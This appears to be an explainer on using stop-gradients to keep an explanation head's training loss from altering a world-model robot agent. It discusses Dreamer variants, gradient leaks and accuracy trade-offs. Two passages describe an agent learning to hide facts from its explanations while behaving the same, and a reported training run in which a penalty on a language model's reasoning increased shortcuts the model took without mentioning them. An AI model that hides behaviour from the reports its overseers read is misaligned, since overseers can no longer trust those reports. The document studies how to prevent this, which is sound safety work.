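# Stop-Gradients and Detached Explanation Heads: Keeping Training Pressure off an Agent's Explanations

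## Explanation heads on world-model agents and why their training matters

An explanation head is a neural network that reads an artificial agent's internal state and describes it in sentences. Researchers add these heads because many capable agents plan in long lists of numbers rather than words, and people who work near these agents want to know what the agents are about to do. The head learns from examples, but the training that improves it can also alter the agent. Engineers can block the most direct way this happens with a stop-gradient, an operation that lets the head read the agent's state but prevents training corrections from passing back to the agent. Judging what this achieves requires some understanding of how the agent plans and learns.

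### A robot that plans without words

Suppose a robot with a camera, wheels and a lifting arm brings crates from warehouse shelves to a loading bay while people collect orders in the same aisles. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, the robot is an *agent* because it observes its surroundings, acts, observes what has changed, and acts again.

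A modest camera image contains nearly a million numbers, most of them useless for deciding where to drive. A network called an encoder compresses each image into a much shorter vector, the *latent state*, which summarises the agent's situation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that this compression keeps the structure that matters for the task and drops the rest. The latent state can also include memory. If someone steps behind a shelf, it can still record that a person is there, even though the current image no longer shows them.

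The encoder is usually part of a larger *world model*, which predicts how the surroundings will change, given the agent's actions. The world model uses the latent state $z_t$ at time $t$ and an action $a_t$ to predict the next latent state, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. The *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions based on the latent state.

The robot can look ahead by combining the policy with the world model. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow, the policy proposes another action from that state, and so on. This sequence of predicted states and proposed actions is an *imagined rollout*. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. The robot can use a rollout to predict that turning into aisle four would cause a collision before it makes the turn.

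Designers use rollouts in different ways. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the agent encodes an image of its goal, predicts where a candidate plan would lead, and scores the plan on the final predicted latent state. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer, a widely used family of algorithms that trains the policy itself inside imagined rollouts. Suppose the warehouse robot is a Dreamer agent. Its policy has learned mostly from imagined experience, and before setting off, the robot can roll that policy forward, say sixteen steps, to get a plan.

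Nobody can read the plan because it consists of latent states, which Barker and Leonetti (2026) call "unintelligible" in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*. The states are hard to read because of how Dreamer trains them. Its training favours states from which other parts of the model can reconstruct the camera image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue, but it does not require the 212th number to stand for "person behind the shelf". That fact may be spread over dozens of numbers, and the arrangement may shift as training continues.

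A useful description of a robot's plan has to cover the expected state of the world as well as the intended actions. Barker and Leonetti give the example of a household robot that announces it will wipe the table, which leaves open whether the robot expects to find objects there and what it would do with them. Reading the predicted latent states directly can also reveal more than converting them back into pictures. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked with a real robot that handled objects such as mugs. They report that a model trained to read the latent states picked up fine details of an outcome that it missed in the reconstructed images.

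### How training changes a network

Each network in the robot is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, often millions of them. Training sets these parameters using a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. One part of the world model's loss is the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the latent state the encoder produced after the next image arrived.

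The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves each parameter the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. If the slope for some parameter is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter decreases by 0.02. Repeating these small steps over many batches of data lowers the loss.

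*Backpropagation* computes all the slopes in one sweep. It works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each earlier number in the calculation contributed to the error. It covers every operation that led to the loss, whichever component of the agent performed it, unless a programmer blocks the sweep somewhere.

A loss of this kind compares an output with a right answer. There is seldom a right answer for where to drive, so the designers instead use *reward*, a number assigned to what happens, such as +1 when a crate reaches the bay and −1 for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate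 one.

### What an explanation head adds

An explanation head turns the latent states of a plan into a description, such as "I will carry the blue crate down aisle four and wait for the person at the corner." The closest existing system to the warehouse example is Somniloquy, which Barker and Leonetti built on Dreamer. Its transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes a sequence of latent states and generates the description one word at a time.

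In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore a simulated room full of coloured objects. They trained a second network to use the agent's internal state to answer questions such as how many blue objects the room held. They wanted anyone to be able to find out what the agent knew by asking questions, without having to inspect its activations. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to describe in words the latent states that their robot's world model predicted.

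The head learns from *target descriptions*, which are examples of what it should have written. Barker and Leonetti used a rule-based narrator, an ordinary program that reads the true state of a simulator (where the robot is, where the objects are) and fills in sentences. The robot doesn't need that information after training. A narrator makes few mistakes, but it can describe only what its designer included, and it needs a simulator that records the facts. People can also write the targets. Barker and Leonetti cite earlier work by Ehsan and colleagues, who trained a network on human annotators' explanations of an agent's individual actions. A vision-language model could also caption recordings of the robot, which would cost less than human labour but introduce the model's own errors.

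The *explanation loss* measures how far the head's output is from the target. For written text, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the head gave to each word in the target. If the target contains the word "four" and the head gave it a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. When there is no target text, the designers can have people rate the explanations and train on the ratings.

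An explanation is accurate if it matches what the world model predicts and what the policy is going to do, but neither figure measures this directly. An explanation scores well if it resembles the target or pleases the rater, so an accurate one can score badly and an inaccurate one can score well. Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that aisle four is empty. "I expect aisle four to be empty" is then an accurate account of the plan, but it will score badly against a narrator's record of the collision that followed. Barker and Leonetti say a main limitation of their tests is that when a description disagrees with the actual outcome, they cannot tell whether the translation or the world model was at fault. Explanations that leave out near misses, meanwhile, get full marks if the narrator has no sentence for them.

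### When a score can change the agent

If training adjusts only the explanation head, a flawed score can make the explanations worse but won't affect how the robot drives. By default, however, the explanation loss also backpropagates through the head into the encoder, because the head takes the encoder's output as its input. The policy acts on the latent states the encoder produces, so a flawed score can then affect the driving too. The agent may change in ways that make its explanations score better without making them more accurate.

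Suppose reviewers rate the robot's explanations and mark down any that mention driving close to people. Engineers train a network to imitate the ratings, which gives them a loss to backpropagate, and they let the gradients flow into the encoder. The ratings would improve if the robot learned to plan wider routes, which is the intended result. They would also improve if the encoder learned to represent nearby people in a form that the policy can use but the explanation head cannot decode. The explanations would then read "the aisle is clear", and the robot would drive exactly as before. Because the ratings are equally good in either case, training on them does not favor wider routes.

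The seriousness of this problem depends a good deal on how explanations are scored. A narrator with access to the simulator's full record penalises a false "the aisle is clear", so training mostly pushes the encoder to keep the facts that the narrator mentions. Reviewers who see only the text offer much less protection.

Google has measured an effect of this kind in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and contributed to no production model, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).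 The same passage reports that signs of shortcut-taking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during training, and that talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible reasoning.

Google generally avoids training directly against the monitors that watch for misbehaviour, or using their output as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this policy with approval but adds that written reasoning is still becoming harder to monitor, possibly in part because training pressure reaches it indirectly.

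A language model produces its reasoning and its answer with the same parameters, so penalizing one readily affects the other. The warehouse robot doesn't need words to act, so its designers can generate them in a separate network and block that network's loss from changing the rest of the agent. This separate network is called a *detached head*.

Leaving the connection in place may help the agent. An explanation loss that reaches the encoder can make the latent states easier to put into words, and the facts worth describing in a warehouse, such as where the crates are and who is in the aisle, are often useful for choosing actions too. Barker and Leonetti leave their translator connected by default because they found that this can improve the agent's task performance.

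*Optimization pressure* is any process by which an explanation's score changes what developers train or keep. It can reach the agent in three ways, and a stop-gradient blocks only the first. On the *gradient path*, backpropagation carries the explanation loss into the agent's parameters. On the *reward path*, an *overseer*, meaning a person or system that reads explanations and acts on them, alters the reward or the data from which the policy learns, as when a warehouse manager marks down plans that sound careless. On the *selection path*, developers train several versions of the agent and keep the one whose explanations score best.

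## How a stop-gradient separates the explanation loss from the agent

A stop-gradient ends the backward sweep of backpropagation at one chosen point. Its usual symbol is sg, and two rules define it:

$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0$$

No ordinary function obeys both rules, because a function whose value is always $x$ has a slope of 1. The second rule is an instruction for the software that computes gradients to treat $x$ as a constant from that point on. Programmers write it as `stop_gradient` or `detach`, depending on the software. The explanation head receives the same numbers with or without it.

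The stop-gradient is older than explanation heads, and one of its uses shows how completely it separates a number's value from its gradient. The DreamerV2 agent builds its latent state from randomly sampled categories, and random sampling has no useful gradient. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, therefore compute the state as $\text{sample} + p - \mathrm{sg}(p)$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities the sample is drawn from. The two copies of $p$ cancel, so the value is just the sample, and the network acts on that. In the backward pass, the sample and $\mathrm{sg}(p)$ contribute nothing, which leaves the gradient of $p$, so the network learns as if it had output the probabilities.

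### The agent's gradient with and without the cut

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the world model, including its encoder, $\psi$ for those of the policy and $\phi$ for those of the explanation head. The latent state is $s$, which is the earlier $z_t$ without the time step. Engineers who train everything together minimise a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{world}}(\theta) + L_{\text{policy}}(\psi, s) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(\phi, s)$$

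The weight $\beta$ sets how much the explanation loss counts. Since $s$ depends on $\theta$, the chain rule gives the world model's gradient as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{world}}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{policy}}}{\partial \theta} + \beta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}$$

The last term is the one that matters here. It moves the encoder towards latent states that earn the head a better score. Now let the head read $\mathrm{sg}(s)$ instead of $s$. The chain in the last term gains a factor:

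$$\beta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(s)}\;\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(s)}{\partial s}\;\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

The middle factor is zero, so the term vanishes however large the explanation loss is. The world model therefore gets the same gradient it would have with no head attached. The stop-gradient doesn't change the head's own gradient, $\beta\,\partial L_{\text{expl}}/\partial\phi$, which depends on $s$ only through its value.

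The stop-gradient also changes what $\beta$ does. Barker and Leonetti set it to 10 because that brought their translation loss to about the size of the image-reconstruction loss. In a connected system, $\beta$ affects how strongly training pushes the latent state towards being easy to describe. In a detached one, it only changes the size of the head's own training steps, so engineers can tune it without affecting the agent.

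*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for a vision system that studies an image through a series of glimpses. One head identifies what is in the image and another chooses where to look next. Both read a shared memory, but a stop-gradient keeps the gaze head's loss from changing that memory. The system trains on the sum of the two losses, and each loss updates its own set of parameters. When the researchers removed the stop-gradient, recognition became substantially worse on all three sets of natural images. Rewarding the gaze head for keeping its choices varied reversed most of the decline, though results still tended to fall short of the original design. The researchers suspect that the gaze head's gradient was too erratic. The gradient of an explanation loss measured against fixed text should be steadier than one estimated from rewards, so the result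 shows that connecting losses can do harm but is a poor guide to how much harm an explanation head would do.

### One training step by hand

A model with a single number in each part shows the effect. The encoder multiplies the input $x = 1$ by $\theta = 2$ to produce the latent state $s = \theta x = 2$. The world model's target is 2, so its prediction is exact and its gradient is zero. The head multiplies the latent state by $\phi = 0.5$ and outputs 1, but its target is 3. Each loss is half the squared error, $\beta$ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no policy.

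The explanation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-3)^2 = 2$, and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial \phi} = (\phi s - 3)\,s = -2 \times 2 = -4, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{expl}}}{\partial \theta} = (\phi s - 3)\,\phi x = -2 \times 0.5 = -1$$

In the connected system, $\phi$ rises by 0.4 to 0.9 and $\theta$ rises by 0.1 to 2.1. The world model's error, which was zero, is now 0.1. In the detached system, the slope with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so $\theta$ stays at 2 while $\phi$ still rises to 0.9.

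| After one step | Connected | Detached |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 2.1 | 2 |
| $\phi$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| World-model loss | 0.005 | 0 |
| Head's output (target 3) | 1.89 | 1.8 |
| Explanation loss | 0.616 | 0.72 |

The connected head is slightly better after this step, because the latent state has moved to help it.

With further steps in the connected system, $\theta$ climbs to about 2.23 after four steps, then returns to 2 as $\phi$ approaches 1.5, where both losses are zero. The disturbance is temporary because the head can eventually reach its target with $\theta$ at 2. If the head is too simple to improve and $\phi$ is stuck at 0.5, $\theta$ settles at 2.8, where the gradients of the two losses cancel and neither target is met. With $\beta = 10$ it would settle near 4.9. A weak head therefore puts more lasting pressure on a connected agent than a capable one does. In the detached system,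 $\theta$ remains at 2 throughout, and a head stuck at 0.5 keeps giving the wrong output.

### Where to place the separation

Placing a stop-gradient at the agent's latent state lets the explanation head and the agent learn at the same time. Das and colleagues trained their question-answering network this way, and Barker and Leonetti also ran a version of Somniloquy with the latent states detached. Engineers can then read explanations during training and catch bad habits early. However, the encoder keeps changing, so a description that fit a latent state earlier in training may not fit the same values later. The next section covers experiments on how much this reduces accuracy.

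Engineers can also train the agent first, freeze its parameters, and then train the head. Wu and colleagues did this when they fitted their vision-language model to a frozen Dreamer world model. Because no training step updates the frozen agent, it doesn't need a stop-gradient to protect it, though adding one avoids computing unused gradients. This approach suits a warehouse robot that goes into service with fixed parameters. However, it provides no explanations while the agent is training, and if the robot later learns a new layout, the head will be out of date until someone retrains it.

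Engineers can also train the explanation head on stored snapshots. During the agent's training, they save latent states to disk with the matching target descriptions, and a separate program trains the head on these files. A saved state is a list of numbers with no record of the operations that produced it, so backpropagation can't reach the agent, even if a programmer forgets the stop-gradient.

Snapshots of latent states go out of date as the agent trains. A state saved early in training came from an older encoder, so a head that learns from old and new states together has to learn several encodings at once. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, stores latent states alongside its past experience so that the world model can resume in the middle of a recorded sequence. After each training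 pass, DreamerV3 writes the fresh latent states back into the store, so a head trained on this store would learn from fairly recent states. Engineers could instead save the whole agent at intervals and train one head for each saved version, which takes more computing but ties every description to a known version of the agent.

### What Dreamer already blocks

Dreamer agents separate the policy from the world model in a similar way. The policy learns to raise the reward that the world model predicts. Better actions would raise it, but so would a world model that predicted more reward for the same actions. *DayDreamer* (2022), which trained physical robots, prevents this by blocking gradients to the world model from both the policy and the critic, a network that estimates future reward. Otherwise, according to the paper, the model's predictions would become incorrect and overly optimistic.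 An explanation score can be inflated in the same way if gradients from the explanation head reach the agent.

The first Dreamer keeps policy training from changing the world model without putting a stop-gradient between them. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) runs the policy inside an imagined rollout and backpropagates from the estimated value of the predicted states, through the world model, to the actions that led there. The gradient carries information about how a different action would have changed the outcome. The training step then updates the policy but not the world model's parameters.

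A gradient can thus pass through a network without updating it, so freezing the world model is not enough to protect the policy from the explanation loss. When the head describes an imagined rollout, each predicted latent state depends on an action that the policy proposed. Without a stop-gradient, the gradient of the explanation loss could flow back through the frozen world model and into the policy. If the same training step updates the policy, the robot will drift towards actions that are easy to describe. A stop-gradient on every latent state that the head reads blocks this route as well as the direct one.

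DreamerV2 also holds the world model fixed while the policy learns. For Atari games, Hafner and colleagues got substantially better results from a method that sends no gradient through the predicted states. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic had estimated, and a stop-gradient makes the difference between outcome and estimate a fixed weight. For continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, backpropagation through the world model worked better. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) follows DreamerV2's method and does not optimise the world model while the policy learns.

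Other stop-gradients operate inside the world model. DreamerV3 uses two losses to measure the gap between the predicted latent state and the encoder's latent state. The first applies a stop-gradient to the encoder's state, so the predicted state moves towards it. The second applies the stop-gradient to the predicted state, so the encoder's state moves instead. The first loss has a weight of 1 and the second 0.1, so the predictor does most of the adjusting. DreamerV2 introduced an earlier form of this balance to keep the encoder from adapting to a poorly trained predictor.

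None of these blocks would stop the gradients from an explanation loss. Dreamer's image and reward predictors are heads too, and their losses are meant to shape the latent state. To see how much each contributes, Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from reward and value prediction. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. An explanation head reads the same latent state, so its loss will also shape that state unless the engineers prevent it. Some DreamerV2 code has a configurable list of the heads that may shape the latent state, and every other head reads the state through a stop-gradient.

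In Dreamer 4, the point where gradients stop changes during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a transformer to predict video, then train it further with heads that predict actions and rewards. The losses from these heads update the transformer at this stage. In the last phase, they freeze the transformer and train only the policy and value heads, using imagined rollouts. Updating the whole transformer in this phase would have brought small additional benefits, but it would have taken more compute and required continued training on the earlier losses to preserve the transformer's other functions.

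Dreamer 4 also has a restriction that is easy to confuse with a stop-gradient. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, each of which can draw on others. The tokens that feed the policy can draw on all the rest, but no other token can draw on them. This keeps the current task from directly influencing the model's predictions about the world. However, the rule restricts information only in the forward calculation. The gradient of the policy's loss still flows back into the transformer during the second phase, because the transformer's parameters process every token. If engineers added explanation tokens under the same rule, the explanations would stay out of the world model's predictions, but the explanation loss would still train the world model.

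### Leaks around a correct stop-gradient

The derivation above assumes that the agent and the head meet only at the latent state. Real training programs often connect them elsewhere.

The simplest mistake is to place the stop-gradient too early. Suppose a trainable layer converts the latent state into features that both the policy and the explanation head use. If the stop-gradient comes before this layer, the explanation loss cannot reach the encoder, but it still updates the layer. This changes the features the policy receives, so the policy may choose different actions. The stop-gradient has to come after the last trainable layer that the policy and the head share. It also has to apply to all of the head's inputs. In DreamerV3, the full latent state joins two vectors, one that carries memory from step to step and one that describes the current moment. If only one of them has a stop-gradient,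 the explanation loss can still affect the agent through the other. This problem is more severe in language models, which have a single set of parameters.

Training an explanation head can change the agent through its normalisation layers, even when no gradient reaches the agent. These layers rescale values by subtracting an average and dividing by a typical spread. Some versions, such as batch normalisation, keep running estimates of both and update them whenever data passes through during training. Suppose the running average is 0, the spread stays at 1 and each new batch counts for a tenth. Engineers send a batch with an average of 5 through the agent's encoder, only to obtain latent states for the head, and the running average becomes 0.5. When the agent later receives an input of 1, the layer outputs 0.5 instead of 1, although no parameter has changed.

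A stop-gradient can't prevent this, because the change happens in the forward calculation. The remedy is to stop updating these estimates whenever a batch is used only for the head, or to use a method that keeps no running estimates. DreamerV3's networks use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector using that vector alone. Running estimates can also exist outside the networks. For example, Dreamer 4 divides each loss by a running estimate of that loss's typical size. This is harmless if every loss has its own estimate, but a single estimate pooled over all the losses would let the explanation loss change the scale of the others.

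Gradient clipping is a subtler leak. Gradients occasionally become very large, and engineers guard against this by limiting their norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the program shrinks the whole gradient to fit. Suppose the agent's gradient has norm 3, the head's has norm 4 and the threshold is 1. On its own, the agent's gradient would shrink by a factor of 1/3, to a norm of 1. If the program clips all parameters together, the combined norm is

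$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

and everything shrinks by 1/5. The agent's update then has norm 0.6 instead of 1.

The explanation loss does not change the direction of any single update to the agent, but it still influences the agent over many updates. The head's gradient is usually large when its descriptions are far from their targets, so the agent's updates shrink most, and it learns least, on the batches that are hardest to describe. For the warehouse robot, these might be the crowded aisles where learning matters most. Some optimisers, including the widely used Adam, divide each gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels a constant shrinkage but not one that varies from batch to batch.

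Engineers can avoid the problem by clipping the gradients of the agent and the head separately, so that the size of the head's gradient doesn't affect how much the agent's gradients shrink. DreamerV3 goes further and clips separately for each weight matrix, limiting the norm of the gradient to 30% of the norm of the matrix.

### Checking that the agent is unchanged

A quick test of the stop-gradient is to backpropagate the explanation loss alone and check that the gradient is exactly zero at every agent parameter. In a related measurement, Hassler and colleagues compared the sizes of their two gradients in the parts of the network that both heads read, and the gaze policy's gradient was zero with the stop-gradient in place. The backpropagation test detects a missing or misplaced stop-gradient, but not leaks through normalisation or clipping.

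A stronger test compares whole training runs. The engineers train the agent once with the head and once without it, from the same starting parameters and random seed, and compare the agents' final parameters. If the separation is complete, these should be identical to the last digit. In the one-parameter example, $\theta$ would be 2 after one step with either a detached head or no head, but 2.1 with a connected head. The comparison should include any running averages that the optimiser and normalisation layers keep, since a difference there will alter later updates.

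The two runs need separate streams of random numbers for the agent and the head. A program generates random numbers in a fixed order from its seed. If initializing the head uses some of them, the agent receives different numbers from then on and explores differently. The runs will diverge even though nothing about the explanations has reached the agent.

Timing can cause a similar false alarm. In *DayDreamer*, the networks learn continuously while the robot collects data, with no fixed number of updates per robot step. A head that slowed each update would therefore give the agent fewer updates for the same experience. The comparison needs a fixed schedule of updates. In practice it also needs a simulator or recorded data, because people in a real warehouse will not walk the same routes twice.

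Two controls make the result easier to trust. The engineers first train the agent twice without the head to confirm that both runs produce the same parameters. Graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the last digits, but most machine-learning software has a slower setting that prevents this. The engineers then remove the stop-gradient and check that the parameters no longer match. If they still match, the engineers are probably comparing the wrong parameters.

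Small differences grow quickly in an agent that gathers its own experience. A change in the last digit of one parameter can eventually change a close decision between two aisles, after which the runs learn from different data. Long runs are therefore a good way to detect a leak, including one through clipping that acts only on occasional large gradients. The size of the final difference is a poor measure of how serious the leak is, so it is more useful to find the first update where the runs differ and examine what the program did there.

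## What detaching the head costs in accuracy and performance

Detaching an explanation head may make the explanations less accurate, because the latent state no longer adapts to suit the head. It may also make the agent worse at its task, because the agent loses a training signal that could have taught it something about its surroundings.

A standard identity shows where the loss of accuracy comes from. Let $Y$ be the target description, $p(Y \mid s)$ the true probability of each description given the latent state $s$, and $q_\phi(Y \mid s)$ the head's estimate of it. The expected cross-entropy loss is

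$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{expl}}] = H(Y \mid s) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid s)\,\|\,q_\phi(Y \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid s)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the latent state were decoded optimally. The KL term measures how much worse the actual head does than an optimal one. Training a detached head reduces only the KL term, while training a connected head can reduce both, because the encoder can learn to keep information it used to discard. If an object is equally likely to be any of 50 kinds and the latent state contains no information about which, the conditional entropy is $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$, and no head of any size can name the object correctly more than 2% of the time.

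### An exploring agent that answers questions

The question-answering experiment by Das and colleagues is an early example of a detached head. Their agent explored an L-shaped room that held objects of 50 kinds (chairs, teddies, tennis balls) in 10 colours. It earned a point for each object it visited, and could earn the points again once it had visited them all. Chairs and teddies were worth the same, so the agent could do well without telling them apart.

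The agent kept its memory in a vector that it updated at every step. The decoder started from this vector, read a question such as "What shape is the green object?" and picked a one-word answer. Das and colleagues scored the answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object might be out of view, so the answer often had to come from memory.

The paper compared three agents that differed in what trained the memory. A plain agent learned from the exploration reward alone. A contrastive agent (CPC|A) also learned to tell its real future observations from those of other episodes. The SimCore agent learned to generate the images it would see up to 16 steps ahead, given its actions.

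Two more systems provide reference points. One answered questions with its images blanked out, which shows how accurate guessing is. The other, which Das and colleagues treat as an upper bound, had no stop-gradient, so it learned exploration and question answering jointly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the nine question types and for all nine combined.

| Question | Guessing | Plain | Contrastive | SimCore | No stop-gradient |
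|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of an object | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Which object is near another | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour of an object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Whether an object is present | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| All nine types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

For SimCore, the overall gap was 3 points, but it varied widely between questions. The detached decoder scored 24 points lower on shape and 11 to 13 points lower on which objects were near each other. It scored the same on colour and 12 points higher on whether an object was present. Das and colleagues suggest that the connected agent may have had to trade some questions off against others, and against exploring.

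The plain and contrastive agents did no better than guessing on shape, although both had visited every object more than once. The contrastive agent was also among the best explorers. An agent can therefore perform its task well even when a detached head can extract almost no information from it.

### Why the decoder's size mattered less than the agent's training

Das and colleagues tested whether a more powerful decoder would give better answers by varying the number of computation steps it took before answering. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the number went from 1 to 12 and fell beyond that. With the plain agent, accuracy never rose above chance, whatever the number of steps.

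This fits the identity above. SimCore's memory held the facts, and a better decoder could recover more of them, which reduced the KL term. The plain agent's memory apparently lacked them, which left the conditional entropy high, and a detached decoder can't reduce that. (The evidence is strong but not conclusive, since a decoder of some other design might have found traces that this one missed.)

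SimCore's memory was richer because its training required the agent to generate the images it would see next. If a red chair stands behind the agent, for example, it has to know that to generate the view after turning round. The contrastive agent only had to pick the real future image out from among false ones, which is easier and for which rough cues may be enough. Its memory still held more than the plain agent's, since a separate network could reconstruct the room's layout from it more accurately, but the question decoder could not name the objects.

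Two further tests make the SimCore result more convincing. Das and colleagues withheld certain combinations of colour and shape from the decoder's training, and it still answered questions about them well above chance, though less accurately than for familiar combinations. They also repeated the comparison in a different simulator without retuning anything, and the three agents ranked in the same order.

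Dreamer agents should be closer to SimCore than to the plain agent, because their world models also learn to reconstruct images. But a small object takes up few pixels, so a model can reconstruct most of an image well and still miss the object. For example, missing a dropped glove in aisle four could barely affect a warehouse robot's reconstruction loss, even if the glove is very important to the people who read the robot's explanations.

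### Somniloquy with and without the gradient

Barker and Leonetti ran the most direct comparison for full descriptions of plans. They trained connected and detached versions of Somniloquy's translator together with DreamerV3. Each plan covered 16 steps, and the results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

The experiments used two environments in which the same action always has the same effect. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, similar to Minecraft, that rewards the agent for achievements such as collecting wood. AI2THOR is a realistic household simulator, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object in a kitchen.

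To score a translation, Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the plan and then compared the translation with the narrator's account of what had happened. They used BLEU-4, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on how many sequences of one to four words the two texts share. This measure can barely penalize a serious mistake. A long description that is correct except for saying "left" instead of "right" keeps most of its score, although the mistake could matter a lot to someone nearby. They also tried other common translation measures and found only small variations.

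In Crafter, both versions translated well throughout training, so the detached translator kept up with an encoder that was still changing. Scores in AI2THOR were lower and more variable during training, and Barker and Leonetti suspect this is because the kitchen is harder to describe. They did not train a translator on a frozen copy of the same agent, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the changing encoder.

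The agents' returns (total reward per episode) did not differ significantly in Crafter. In AI2THOR, the connected agent's returns appeared higher and more consistent, but its translations looked slightly worse, perhaps because a more successful agent reaches more varied situations to describe.

A third environment tested whether translations convey uncertainty. Barker and Leonetti built a small grid world in MiniGrid with teleporters that send the agent to a random location. A single plan can't match a random outcome except by luck, so they sampled 30 plans from each starting state and counted how often the translations mentioned each destination. They compared these frequencies $\hat{P}$ with the true probabilities $P$ using the total variation distance:

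$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, \hat{P}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - \hat{P}(x)|$$

Suppose a teleporter leads to each of two rooms half the time, and 18 of the 30 translations mention the north room. The frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, so their distance from the true probabilities is 0.1. Even a perfect translator with a perfect world model would average about 0.07 with 30 samples, so sampling alone accounts for much of that distance. Barker and Leonetti found that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". The connected agent's returns were again steadier.

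Overall, the translations were about equally good whether or not the translator was connected, so the case for connecting it by default, as Barker and Leonetti do, rests on weak evidence that this improves the agent's performance. The higher return comes from one kitchen task, and they tried only one loss weight, 10. The narrator also worked from the simulator's true state, so the translation loss gave the connected world model information about objects that the detached one had to infer from images. The kitchen agent may have gained from this information rather than from language. Training a third version to predict the same facts as plain numbers would settle this.

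The tests also can't separate translation errors from world-model errors. Connecting the translator changes both, so similar BLEU scores don't show that the translators were equally good. A connected translator could be reading a clearer latent state from a world model that predicts slightly worse, and the score would look the same. (They also use translations as a reward for training new policies, which a later section takes up.)

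### When learning to explain teaches the agent

Some researchers keep the explanation head attached on purpose. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to predict explanations so that predicting them would change how the agents represented the world. They did not need the explanations after training.

The agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be the only green one, while each shape, texture and position was shared by two objects. The agent had to compare all four objects on every feature, because comparing only three could lead to a wrong answer. During training, an explanation head learned to describe the object next to the agent and, after each choice, to state why the choice was right or wrong. The head's gradient flowed back into the agent's memory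 and visual encoder.

In a harder version, each episode had four rounds, and only one feature counted throughout. In the first three rounds, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change an object's colour, shape or texture and see which kind of oddity earned a reward. The fourth round carried most of the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Choosing at random among the four objects would give 25%.

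| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3 | 61.9 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7 | 29.5 |
| Experiments with the wand, easy | 96.9 | 24.0 |
| Experiments with the wand, hard | 90.5 | 24.6 |

Lampinen and colleagues did not test a detached head, but a correctly detached head leaves the agent as it would be with no head. The right-hand column is therefore a fair estimate of how a detached agent would perform. On these tasks, detaching the head would make the agent lose anything from 29 points to nearly all of its ability.

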